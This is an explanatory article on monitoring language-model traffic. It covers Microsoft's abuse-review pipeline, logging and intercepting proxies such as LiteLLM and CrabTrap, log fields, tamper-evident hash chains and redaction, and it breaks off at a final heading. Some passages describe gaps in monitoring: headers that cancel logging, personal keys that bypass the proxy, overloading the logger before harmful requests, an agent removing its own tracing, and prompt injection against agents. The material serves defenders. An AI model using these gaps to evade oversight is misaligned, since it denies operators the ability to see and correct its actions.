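# Monitoring language-model traffic in production: logging proxies, periodic human review and trust scores

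## What monitoring model traffic involves, from request to decision

Monitoring language-model traffic means recording what people and programs send to a language model and what comes back, scoring those records for risk, and passing a small part of them to people who decide what to do. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most organisations reach one over a network, so someone along the way can record each request and response. Organisations monitor this traffic to catch misuse, such as fraud or the production of child sexual abuse material, and to notice when a model answers badly or an automated agent does something its owner did not want.

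The basic unit of monitoring is the exchange, which is one request to a language model and its response, including any tool calls. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, for example to search a database or send an email. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot where a parcel is, the exchange includes the shop's instructions to the model, the customer's question, the model's call to the order system and the reply. A conversation is a series of exchanges, and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) can produce hundreds from a single instruction.

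Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that prompts and replies are not stored in the model. A history of use exists only if someone has built a separate system to store it.

### Who can watch, and what they see

The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, receives the requests of all its customers and can therefore notice the same trick arriving from several accounts. It knows much less about the people behind those requests. Many of its customers are deployers, organisations that build a product or internal tool on its model, and one deployer's account may carry the traffic of thousands of users whom the provider cannot tell apart. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research reporting that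 the developer of a model does not know how people use it unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on.

The provider is not always the company that trained the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own Azure cloud and states that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore cannot check that traffic for misuse, so Microsoft has to do it.

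A deployer sees only one application, but in detail. It knows its users' logins and histories, and it can follow a task through the steps between model calls. Microsoft's *Foundry Control Plane*, a product for companies that build agents, records an agent's entire run: inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls, outputs, delay and cost. When an agent uses a tool, the model provider sees only the model's request and whatever result the application sends back, not what the tool did in between. But the deployer cannot see traffic from other applications, so it cannot tell whether a user it has just banned is carrying on through another product.

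The third kind of watcher is a company that monitors its own staff and agents. Microsoft sells a suite for this called Purview. According to a Microsoft notice to administrators, a setting lets Purview store the prompts and responses of applications and agents built on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI applications, and use them for audits, legal discovery and the detection of insider risks. An administrator has to switch the setting on, and its worldwide rollout began in May 2026. Applying a Purview security policy to a particular person's exchanges also requires a token that identifies the user. If an application sends all its requests under one shared key, the company gets a record of the requests that doesn't identify who made them.

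Employers also miss model use outside the systems they monitor. One participant in the NIST workshops listed "Not knowing who's using what systems where" as a problem, including on personal devices. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot on a private account leaves no trace in the company's logs. Models with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines without a central provider watching.

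Coverage is the share of all model traffic that a monitoring system records. It limits what later steps can catch, because an unrecorded exchange can't be scored or reviewed. Deployers and employers often raise coverage with a logging proxy, a server between an application and a model that forwards and records each exchange. Vendors also sell such servers as AI gateways or LLM gateways.

### Checks before the answer and checks afterwards

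Some checks run while the user waits. Microsoft's guardrails, formerly called content filters, evaluate each prompt and reply and block material above a set severity. Customers can change the severity thresholds themselves but need Microsoft's approval to turn the guardrails off. The guardrails don't store the text they analyse, according to *Data Storage in Azure OpenAI Service* (Agustinmantaras, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog. A customer's comment under the post reproduces one refusal. The guardrails rated a prompt "safe" for hate, sexual content and self-harm and "medium" for violence, found no jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to drop its rules), and returned an error message instead of an answer.

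This kind of check can prevent harm, but it has to finish within the time a user will tolerate. When it wrongly blocks a request, a legitimate user gets no answer.

Checks that run after delivery are too late to stop the answer they examine, but they can take minutes or days. They can compare an exchange with others from the same account, which matters when a series of requests looks alarming but no single request does. They can also use a slower, more expensive model or a human reviewer. Human review of ordinary traffic nearly always happens at this stage, because few users would wait for a reviewer before getting an answer.

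The two kinds of check often share components. At Microsoft, the classifiers that rate severity also supply the signals for the later search for patterns. But filtering leads to a decision about a piece of text, while monitoring after the fact mostly leads to decisions about an account.

### Scores, errors and a running example

A risk score is an estimate of how likely an exchange is to be harmful or against policy. When the score passes a threshold, the system flags the exchange or the account behind it. Risk scores are easy to confuse with trust scores, a term vendors and researchers use for at least two other measures. An answer trust score is an estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be correct, so accurate instructions for making a poison would score well despite being harmful. An account trust score summarizes how far an account's history and verified identity justify giving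 it access.

Four quantities describe how well flags work:

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, before anyone has computed a score.
- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the system flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful.

The false-positive rate and precision both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them. The false-positive rate is the chance that the system will flag an innocent request, which affects harmless users. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that were worth reading, which affects reviewers. A low false-positive rate does not guarantee good precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. When harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a small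 fraction of the harmless ones can make up most of what reviewers read.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 200 a day. Those 200 are the review budget, the number of exchanges that people can read in a given time. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any provider. A real operator wouldn't know how many exchanges were harmful, because the ones its system missed are not labelled. In this example, reviewers can read only 0.02% of the traffic, so some rule has to choose which exchanges they see.

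Escalation follows a reviewer's judgement. It means passing a flagged case to someone with more authority or applying a stronger measure, up to a ban or a report to the police.

### One documented pipeline: Microsoft's abuse monitoring

Microsoft publishes a description of how it handles suspected misuse of the models it hosts on Azure. The system began with OpenAI's models and now covers a wider group, which Microsoft called Azure Direct Models in May 2026 and Models sold by Azure a month later. Microsoft says the process starts with content classification, in which classifier models scan prompts and outputs for harmful text and images, sort them into categories and assign a severity to each.

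In the next stage, algorithms and rules of thumb score the customer's pattern of use rather than a single exchange. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is urgent, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Microsoft gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of intent. A crime novelist whose prompts occasionally trigger the violence classifier should therefore score well below an account that tries one jailbreak after another, even if the novelist's worst prompt looks more harmful.

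Exchanges that the classifiers flag, or that form part of a suspicious pattern, may then go into a sample for review. The first reviewer is normally another language model, which confirms or rejects the system's analysis. Microsoft does not store the prompts and outputs in this automated review or use them to train models.

Authorised Microsoft employees review traffic when the automated review does not reach the required confidence in a complex case or is unavailable. They confirm or correct the earlier finding using written guidelines. To see the text, an employee must use a Secure Access Workstation, a locked-down computer for sensitive tasks, and get Just-In-Time approval from a team manager for each access request. Microsoft says reviewers look up individual exchanges by request ID, so they cannot browse a customer's traffic freely. The store that holds text for human review keeps each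 customer's data logically separate and is in the same geography as the customer's resources. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Once the evidence of abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer typically gets a chance to explain it or to fix the problem and prevent a repeat. If the customer does nothing, or the abuse is bad enough, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. The customer is usually a deployer, so misconduct by a few end users can put a whole product's access at risk, which gives deployers a reason to do their own monitoring.

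The order of these steps is fairly recent. The June 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* mentioned only human reviewers, and the current version's change log shows that AI review was added on 18 November 2024. The rules on what reviewers may read have also changed. In June 2024 they could read an exchange only if the system had flagged it. The May 2026 wording also lets them read exchanges that are part of a potentially abusive pattern of use, which appears to include messages that no classifier flagged. Reviewers probably need this wider access to judge a pattern.

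The documentation is unusually concrete about who does what, but Microsoft gives no threshold, sampling rate or error rate for any of the steps. An outsider can therefore follow what happens to a flagged exchange but cannot estimate how many harmful exchanges are flagged.

### Switching off storage and human review

Some customers do not want Microsoft employees to read the text they handle, or have no right to share it with them. Microsoft offers these customers modified abuse monitoring, under which it does not store prompts and outputs for abuse review or have people read them. Only customers and partners who are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can qualify, and Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. An approved customer can confirm that storage is off in the settings of its Azure subscription, where the attribute "ContentLogging"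 appears with the value "false". If storage is still on, the attribute does not appear.

The option does not end monitoring, since automated review may continue as prompts and answers pass through. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Detecting recurring abuse requires some record across requests, so Microsoft presumably keeps a tally of results even when it does not store the text, though it does not say so.

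Microsoft cautions that without human review, detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate", but it doesn't say by how much. People step in when the automated reviewer is unsure, so removing them should reduce accuracy mostly in ambiguous cases, such as a security firm whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In those cases, the model may miss abuse or flag an innocent customer. Microsoft advises customers who have opted out of human review to be ready to answer its notices if they want to avoid an interruption of service.

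### How long Microsoft keeps the text

In June 2023, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) quoted Microsoft's statement that it stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The same sentence was still in the documentation a year later.

Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, reported that the sentence was still in an archived copy of 23 September 2024 but had gone by February 2025. A Microsoft employee replied that the company still kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Less than a week before, the post by Agustinmantaras had said that the system may capture a sample of a customer's exchanges if its algorithms flag a possible violation. The two accounts differ on whether Microsoft stores all prompts and outputs or only those that look suspicious.

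The version of the data page in force in May 2026 describes a store for text awaiting human review but gives no retention period. The old figure still appears elsewhere, for instance in a guide by IntuitionLabs for life sciences buyers. The timing suggests that Microsoft dropped the sentence when it introduced AI review in November 2024, because a model can read exchanges as they pass without a month-long archive of everything. That is an inference, and a customer who needs a firm number would have to get it from Microsoft in writing. For preview features, Microsoft separately reserves the right to store inputs and outputs to monitor for abuse.

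### The state of practice in 2026

One company's documentation cannot show what is normal. The broadest attempt to find out is NIST AI 800-4, a survey published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started from 23 papers and followed citations and suggestions until it had 87. In April and May 2025 it also held three online workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. (Those figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives the number of participants as over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers by the same themes.

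The scheme has six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: whether the system is transparent to the people who use it and of high quality.
- Security: whether the system is safe from attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and other rules.
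- Large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Abuse monitoring like Microsoft's falls under both security and compliance, since the same exchange can be misuse and a breach of the terms of service. Rao and colleagues found that compliance was among the less discussed categories, and they identify minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap. One workshop participant said that many organisations do not watch for violations when others adapt a model to produce abuse material. The survey also cites research in which Kevin Klyman, one of its co-authors, found little public information on how developers respond to violations or whether they offer an appeal. Microsoft's published procedure, which includes notice by email and a chance to explain, partly fills that gap for one provider.

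Participants also complained that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. They described human involvement as costly. The survey lists scaling human-driven monitoring during rapid rollouts as a separate barrier, and cites a warning from the literature that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

These findings are reported opinions. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, nobody recorded the sessions, and the quotations come from notes. The survey can show that practitioners lack agreed methods, and it describes best practices and even common terminology as "nascent". It did not measure how many organisations monitor their traffic or how many harmful exchanges they catch.

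It lists as an open question how to balance and integrate automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Participants asked how human annotation should interact with the use of one model to judge another's output. Microsoft has a model review first and a person review when the model's confidence is low. How well this works depends on how often the model is wrong with high confidence, because those cases never reach a person.

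## How a logging proxy records requests and responses

An application sends its language-model requests to a web address (the base URL) and identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. To add a logging proxy, a developer changes the base URL to the proxy's address. Usually the only other change is the key. *What is an AI gateway?*, a guide from the monitoring-software vendor Langfuse, says these two changes are enough to route the coding agents Claude Code and Codex through the company's own gateway.

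### One request from start to finish

LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* documents the path through LiteLLM, a common open-source proxy. Suppose the shop's chatbot uses it. The chatbot sends the customer's question about the parcel together with a virtual key, which the proxy's operator issued and which works only at the proxy. The proxy looks up the key, first in a fast cache and then, if necessary, in a database, to identify the caller and check its budget. It also limits how many requests and tokens a key, user or team may send per minute. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, often a word or part of one.)

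A router then chooses a provider and can fall back on another if the first one fails. The proxy converts the request into that provider's format and replaces the virtual API key with the provider's real one. Keeping the real key in the proxy also makes the log more complete, because an application that has never held the key can't use the company's account without going through the proxy. *sproxy (secure proxy)*, a small open-source tool, does the same for other secrets. The program holds only a placeholder, which the tool replaces with the real secret when the request goes to an approved host. The placeholder stops working when the session ends.

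Providers usually stream long answers in small chunks as the model generates them. The proxy passes on each chunk as it arrives and keeps a copy. When the stream ends, the proxy joins the copies into a complete answer, including any tool calls that arrived in fragments. If the user closes the window halfway, the proxy may have only part of the answer and should mark the record as incomplete. Streaming also limits what the proxy can block. A check that needs the whole answer finishes only after the user has seen most of it, so a proxy meant to stop harmful answers has to hold chunks back and make the user wait.

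The proxy normally writes the record after sending the answer. LiteLLM logs in a background task, so the user doesn't wait for a database write. GitLab's engineers also wanted to remove passwords and personal data from prompts before storing them. *Secure, Compliant, Zero-Latency Logging for Model Gateway*, an engineering proposal for GitLab's own gateway, would do this in the background so that it doesn't slow down the answer.

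### What a record contains

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names and formats for the data that software records about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI describe each call to a model as a span, which is a record of one operation with a start and an end. The table below applies them to the parcel question, at the point where the chatbot has sent the order system's reply back to the model. The values are invented, but the field names and requirement levels follow the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

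| Content | OpenTelemetry field | Example value | Requirement level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | start and end of the span | 09:14:03.120 to 09:14:05.480 | part of every span |
| Caller | none in the generative-AI list | shop chatbot, virtual key 17 | operator's own field |
| End user | none in the generative-AI list | customer 48213 | operator's own field |
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_7f3a | required when available |
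| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | example-model | required when available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | example-model-2026-08 | recommended |
| Instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | "Answer questions about orders." | opt-in |
| Prompt and history | `gen_ai.input.messages` | the customer's question, the model's call to the order system, and the result | opt-in |
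| Response | `gen_ai.output.messages` | "Your parcel will arrive today." | opt-in |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 412 and 9 | recommended |
| Policy decision | none in the generative-AI list | allowed, no rule matched | operator's own field |

The conventions record the requested model separately from the model that answered because a general name such as "example-model" can point to a new version without notice. A reviewer investigating why answers changed needs the exact version. Tool calls appear inside the messages, each with an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments. If the application also records its own work, it records the tool's execution in a separate span.

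Instructions, prompts and responses matter most to a reviewer, but they are optional fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions. Tools should not record them by default, because the text is sensitive and often large. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the span, so that an engineer investigating a slow server doesn't automatically get access to customers' conversations. A company that installs standard monitoring with the default settings can therefore discover months later that it recorded token counts for every exchange but no text to review.

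Log size is a constraint because most applications resend the whole conversation with every request. If each of 20 exchanges adds 500 tokens, the conversation contains 10,000 tokens, but the 20 records together contain 105,000. The repetition helps monitoring because if the record of the third exchange is missing, its text is still in the record of the fourth.

Gateways fill some of the gaps with their own fields. *Logging*, part of Cloudflare's AI gateway documentation, lists extra fields for requests that match a data-loss rule, which looks for sensitive information. These fields record the action ("FLAG" or "BLOCK"), the rule that matched, and whether the match was in the request, the response or both. OpenTelemetry's attribute list, *Gen AI*, has general fields for the name, numerical score, label and explanation of an evaluation result. An operator could use these for a risk score. The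 label is needed because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

The conventions are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each message with the three fields for instructions, input and output. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, explains that the many small events were hard to search and connect. Version 1.37 also renamed the field for the provider. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the generative-AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found them still marked "Development" there on 21 August, with no official release. The monthly summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mention no release up to October. The same information may therefore appear under two names in a year of logs, so an operator who wants to search them should store the version of the conventions with each record.

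### Three places to record traffic

LiteLLM and similar tools are reverse proxies, meaning that applications deliberately send requests to them as if they were the provider. This gives an organisation one place to record the traffic of many applications, in one format. As Langfuse points out, the logs cover only the call to the model. They show what the application sent, but not what led to it, such as which document a search returned or which earlier step of an agent went wrong.

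An intercepting proxy sits on the route out of a machine and handles all web traffic, including requests to services other than models. Most of that traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it. It presents the application with a certificate it signed itself, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. This works only if the application trusts the proxy's certificate, and some programs accept only a specific certificate. The operator can record what an agent does as well as what it asks a model. If an agent reads a customer list and then posts it to an outside website, an intercepting proxy would record the post itself, but a reverse proxy in front of the model would not. Connections that don't use web protocols are harder to cover. For example, according to sproxy's documentation, its usual method of inserting keys does not work for PostgreSQL,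 a common database.

Tracing code runs inside the application. Developers add a library that records each step, including searches, planning and the use of local tools, and links the steps in a trace. The trace can also include the user's login. But every development team has to install the library, and a developer in a hurry could remove it. It also offers weak protection against the application itself, since an agent with permission to change its own code could remove the tracing.

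Langfuse recommends combining a gateway with tracing and passing the same user and session identifiers through both. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, also describes the two as complementary. Both companies have something to sell at each layer, but the technical argument holds regardless. Which design matters more depends on whom the organisation distrusts. An engineer needs the trace to find out why a well-behaved chatbot gave a bad answer, but catching an employee or agent that might evade monitoring requires a recorder placed where they can't change it.

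### CrabTrap, a proxy that also blocks

The financial technology company Brex released *CrabTrap*, an open-source intercepting proxy, in 2026. Brex runs agents that hold real credentials for its business systems, and it wanted to stop them from taking destructive actions, whether by mistake or because someone had hidden instructions in text they read. Each agent's settings send all its web requests through CrabTrap. The operator can also add firewall rules that block direct connections, so an agent can't bypass the proxy by ignoring its settings.

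CrabTrap first compares each request with fixed rules about addresses and request types, which takes microseconds. A rule that denies a request overrides one that allows it. If no rule matches, a language model reads the request and a policy written in plain English, then returns "ALLOW" or "DENY" with a reason. CrabTrap stores all requests in a database, so an administrator can replay old requests against a new draft of the policy and see which decisions would differ.

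A second model-based tool usually samples an agent's past requests and drafts a policy that fits them, which people then edit. Brex says that a few days of traffic produced policies that "matched human judgment on the vast majority of held-out requests", meaning requests the tool had not used to write the policy. Brex doesn't give the percentage, the number of requests or a breakdown of the errors.

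Even a high percentage of agreement would be hard to interpret. If people would have denied 1 request in 100, a policy that allowed everything would agree with them 99% of the time. It would be more useful to know what share of bad requests CrabTrap let through and what share of good ones it stopped. Learning a policy from past behaviour is also risky, because if an agent had been sending too much data to an outside service for weeks, that would look normal. People are meant to catch this when they edit the policy, but Brex's statement doesn't make clear how much editing the successful policies needed.

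Brex's CrabTrap also gives the judging model at most 4 KB of headers (the technical information at the start of a web request) and cuts the body off at 16 KB, warning the model that text is missing. This stops an attacker from burying the policy under filler, but the model doesn't see the end of a long request. Brex says that packaging the request as structured data prevents hidden instructions from taking effect. That claim seems too strong, because the model still has to read the attacker's words even though the format separates them from the policy.

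### What the record leaves out

Some traffic never reaches the proxy, such as requests made with a developer's personal API key or by a new tool that connects to a provider directly. Firewall rules and centrally held keys prevent most of this on machines the organisation controls. An operator can measure what remains by comparing the proxy's records with the provider's bill. If the provider charged for 1,000,000 requests and the proxy recorded 985,000, the proxy captured 98.5% of that account's requests. The comparison misses requests made through accounts the organisation doesn't pay for.

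Other traffic passes through the proxy unrecorded at the caller's request. Cloudflare's gateway logs requests by default, but an application can add a header that cancels the log entry for a single request, or one that keeps the token count and cost but drops the text. LiteLLM accepts a header that turns off a chosen logging destination. Developers have good reasons to use these headers, for example when a request contains medical data. But the headers weaken abuse monitoring, because the person being monitored may control them. An operator can remove them before they reach the gateway. Cloudflare's headers also don't affect its separate log export.

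A complete record of a request may still lack most of the conversation. Some services, including OpenAI's Assistant threads and Amazon's Bedrock agent sessions, keep the history on the provider's side, so the application sends only the newest message and an identifier. A reviewer who opens the record might see only "Yes, do the second one". The monitoring system has to collect the earlier records by session, and if one is missing, its text can't be recovered from later requests because they don't repeat it.

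The log may also lack the model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, but some providers return only a summary of that text or none of it, and a proxy can't record text that the provider doesn't send. OpenTelemetry's list has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so an operator can learn that a model used 5,000 tokens to produce a two-line answer without being able to read them.

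Logs also often fail to show who made each request, because several people share a key. Giving each employee a separate key, as Langfuse's gateway does, solves this inside a company. For a public product, the application has to add a customer identifier to each request, and the proxy relies on it to add the right one.

The logged text can also differ from what the model received, because a proxy that converts between providers' formats may lose part of a conversation without reporting an error. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) presents a test for such losses and covers LiteLLM, Portkey, Bifrost and other conversion software. The safest point to copy a request is therefore after conversion, just before the proxy sends it to the provider. An organisation that uses someone else's gateway doesn't have that option, and it has little reason to rely on the gateway's logs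 if the gateway bills inaccurately. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared third-party gateways with the model vendors' own services and found that one charged 62.8% more than the expected cost and another 7.6% more, while several matched it exactly.

Finally, records can disappear between the proxy and the store. A background logger holds records in a queue, and they are lost if the queue fills up or the machine crashes. At 1,000,000 exchanges a day, or about 12 per second, a queue with room for 10,000 records would fill in about 14 minutes if the store stopped responding. At ten times that load, it would fill in under 90 seconds. *llm-proxy*, an open-source proxy from the education company sofatutor, retries failed deliveries and can keep its queue in memory or in Redis, a separate data store. A queue outside the proxy can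 survive a proxy crash. Records will also be missing if an operator forgets that sampling is on. Many monitoring systems keep only a fraction of spans to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but discards most of the exchanges that a reviewer might need.

### When the proxy or the logger fails

An operator has to decide in advance whether the system should stop traffic when a part breaks (fail closed) or let traffic continue without that part (fail open). By default, a reverse proxy usually fails closed, because applications that hold only virtual keys can't reach the model without it. A background logger usually fails open, because applications still get answers when it goes down, although the exchanges are no longer recorded.

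Suppose the proxy or logger in the running example is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. About 30,000 exchanges a month would then go unanswered if the system fails closed, or unrecorded if it fails open, and about 3 of the unrecorded exchanges would be harmful. Few companies would shut down a shopping assistant to avoid losing the records of 3 harmful exchanges, particularly as reviewers can read only a tiny share of the traffic.

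The calculation assumes that failures and harmful requests are unrelated. An attacker who can overload the logger may do so just before sending harmful requests, and then the expected loss is much higher than 3. The harm from an unrecorded exchange also varies. A wrong answer about a parcel does little damage, but an agent with access to a payment system can do a lot in 43 minutes. It makes sense to fail closed for agents that can act on important systems and fail open for low-risk chat.

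A proxy that fails closed on logging has to save each request before forwarding it, so the user also waits for the write. A compromise with less delay is to save records on the proxy's own disk, send them to the main store later, and stop accepting requests only when the disk is nearly full. Some operators may prefer to give applications a spare provider key for emergencies. This keeps the service running when the proxy is down, but it is also a permanent way to bypass the proxy, so any use of the key should trigger an alert.

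### How much delay a proxy adds

Published measurements suggest that forwarding and recording take very little time compared with the model's own response. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) tested a proxy that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. The proxy added a few milliseconds to each request, while a model call took about a second. The researchers also alternated 100 streamed answers through the proxy with 100 direct ones, and the gaps between chunks were the same.

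Converting between formats is faster still. In *LLM-Rosetta* (2026), each round trip from one provider's format to a common format and back took a median of less than 80 microseconds over 1,000 repetitions on one processor core. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) tested a company gateway under heavier load, with a simulated model that always answered in 110 milliseconds. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 virtual users changed the delay the gateway added by no more than 1 millisecond. The test covered checking the caller, choosing the model, attaching the key and rewriting the request. According to the paper, delay in production depends on which policies an operator switches on.

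The researchers in these three papers tested their own systems. Vendors also test their own products, and they have a stronger interest in the result. In *Benchmarking the LiteLLM Rust AI Gateway*, Jaffer reports that a new version of his company's proxy adds about one-seventh as much delay as its closest competitor. LiteLLM has admitted that an earlier version failed at around 1,000 requests per second. The average load in the running example is less than one-eightieth of that, so even the old version would probably have handled it.

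Independent comparisons cover narrower questions. The study of third-party gateways found that the stability of response times varied widely among ten services, and that one was much less stable than the vendors' own platforms. The researchers tested from outside, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was the gateway, the network or a different model behind it. In August 2026 computesdk ran an open-source benchmark of six gateways, which others can repeat. LLM Gateway's *Ranked #1 on an Independent AI Gateway Benchmark* reports that its product won because its slowest responses were faster than its rivals' slowest, although its median response wasn't the fastest. The winner wrote that account, so the benchmark's own data would be a better guide for a buyer.

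A proxy that also judges requests adds a second model call. Brex says that latency was not a problem, because fixed rules handle most traffic and the judge ran on fewer than 3% of requests in one production use. If a judgement takes one second and 3% of requests are judged, the average delay is 30 milliseconds per request, but the judged requests are each delayed by the full second and the rest by almost nothing.

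### Detecting altered records

People with access to a log may want to change it, for example to hide their own misuse or cover up a break-in. Append-only storage makes this harder by allowing new records but blocking changes to old ones and their deletion. An administrator who controls the storage may still be able to lift this restriction or replace the log with an edited copy.

A hash chain helps to detect such changes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. For each new record, the logger computes

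hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, text of record *n*)

where H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. If someone edits record 500,000 of a day's 1,000,000, its stored hash no longer matches the text. A person who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch, and will also notice if someone has deleted, inserted or reordered records in the middle.

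A forger who controls the whole log can avoid detection by recomputing every hash from the edited record onwards, which is quick on an ordinary computer. To prevent that, the operator regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the forger's reach, such as an auditor. If the forger then edits an earlier record, the recomputed hash won't match the auditor's copy. The forger can still change or delete records written since the last copy without being detected. In the running example, with hourly copies and even traffic, that is at most about 42,000 records.

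A valid hash chain proves only that the records haven't changed since the auditor received the hash. If an application reported the wrong customer, the chain preserves the error. It also can't reveal exchanges that bypassed the proxy or that the logger dropped before adding them to the chain. Numbering requests when they arrive, rather than when the logger writes them, exposes dropped records as gaps in the sequence. The chain doesn't show whether anyone has read or copied the log.

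Digital signatures can cover part of what a hash chain misses. *AEX* (2026) proposes tracing a model's response back through several proxies, using keys published by the provider and each proxy. This would let an auditor check a response without trusting the proxy that logged it, but the provider would have to take part. In a small test of a prototype on local machines, checking took a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple request and 0.7 milliseconds for one with a longer history.

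Tamper-evident storage also has to allow for lawful deletion, since removing a customer's text from a simple chain breaks the chain. Storing the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends for other reasons, avoids the problem. The chain then contains a hash of each text instead of the text, and can still be verified after the operator deletes the original. The logger should add a secret random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value when the text is deleted. Otherwise, anyone could guess a short message such as "yes" and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

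## Keeping the logs: privacy, security and law

A log that nobody can alter is still a risk to the people whose words it contains. Employees paste contracts, source code and passwords into prompts, and members of the public describe their illnesses and debts. Storing very little would help protect them, but misuse that develops slowly shows up only in a long and detailed record. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, so a reviewer needs to see both, and to know that they came from the same account, before suspecting an attack.

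In the running example, a 30-day log holds 30,000,000 exchanges, of which about 3,000 are harmful. Anyone who steals the log would also get about 29,997,000 harmless exchanges.

### Exposed logs, stolen keys and a court order

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Anyone who found the address could query the database from a web browser until DeepSeek closed it in response to Wiz's report.

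A logging proxy is also a target because it holds the real provider keys for all the applications behind it. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The added code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. If those secrets include the password to the log database, the attackers can read the stored conversations too. Operators can reduce this risk by installing only versions they have tested and by keeping the database password off the machine that runs the proxy.

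Courts can also override a company's plans to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API traffic. It did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

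### Redaction before storage

Redaction means removing private details from text before storing it. Simple rules can find card numbers and email addresses because these have a fixed form. Names and medical details don't, so redaction tools use trained models to find them. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, uses this method for names and similar items, but Microsoft warns in the documentation that it may not find everything.

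*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested how much personal detail remains after a language model redacts a chat. The researchers wrote 100 artificial medical chats and asked four small models to summarise each one without personally identifiable information. The table shows the percentage of chats whose summaries still contained each detail.

| Model | Age | Gender | Symptoms | Disease |
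| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22 | 53 | 27 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2 | 53 | 42 | 39 |
| LLaMA 3 (8B) | 35 | 57 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44 | 63 | 92 | 73 |

These figures probably overstate how often a purpose-built redaction tool would fail. The instructions gave names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses as examples of what to leave out, but not illnesses, which are hard to omit from a summary of a medical question. In a second test, the chats contained a secret API key, which clearly should be removed. The Claude model included the key in 56 of 100 summaries, but the users in those chats had asked for it to appear exactly as written.

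Even a very good tool misses a lot at scale. Suppose 5% of the exchanges in the running example contain a password or an identifying detail, and the tool misses 1% of those exchanges. The log would still collect 500 of them a day, or 15,000 over 30 days.

Redaction can also remove the evidence. If someone uses a chatbot to track a former partner, the partner's name and address make the requests alarming. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Person 1", lets a reviewer see that 40 requests concern the same person. But the system then needs a table linking labels to names, which needs as much protection as the original text.

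### Storing less, deleting sooner and limiting access

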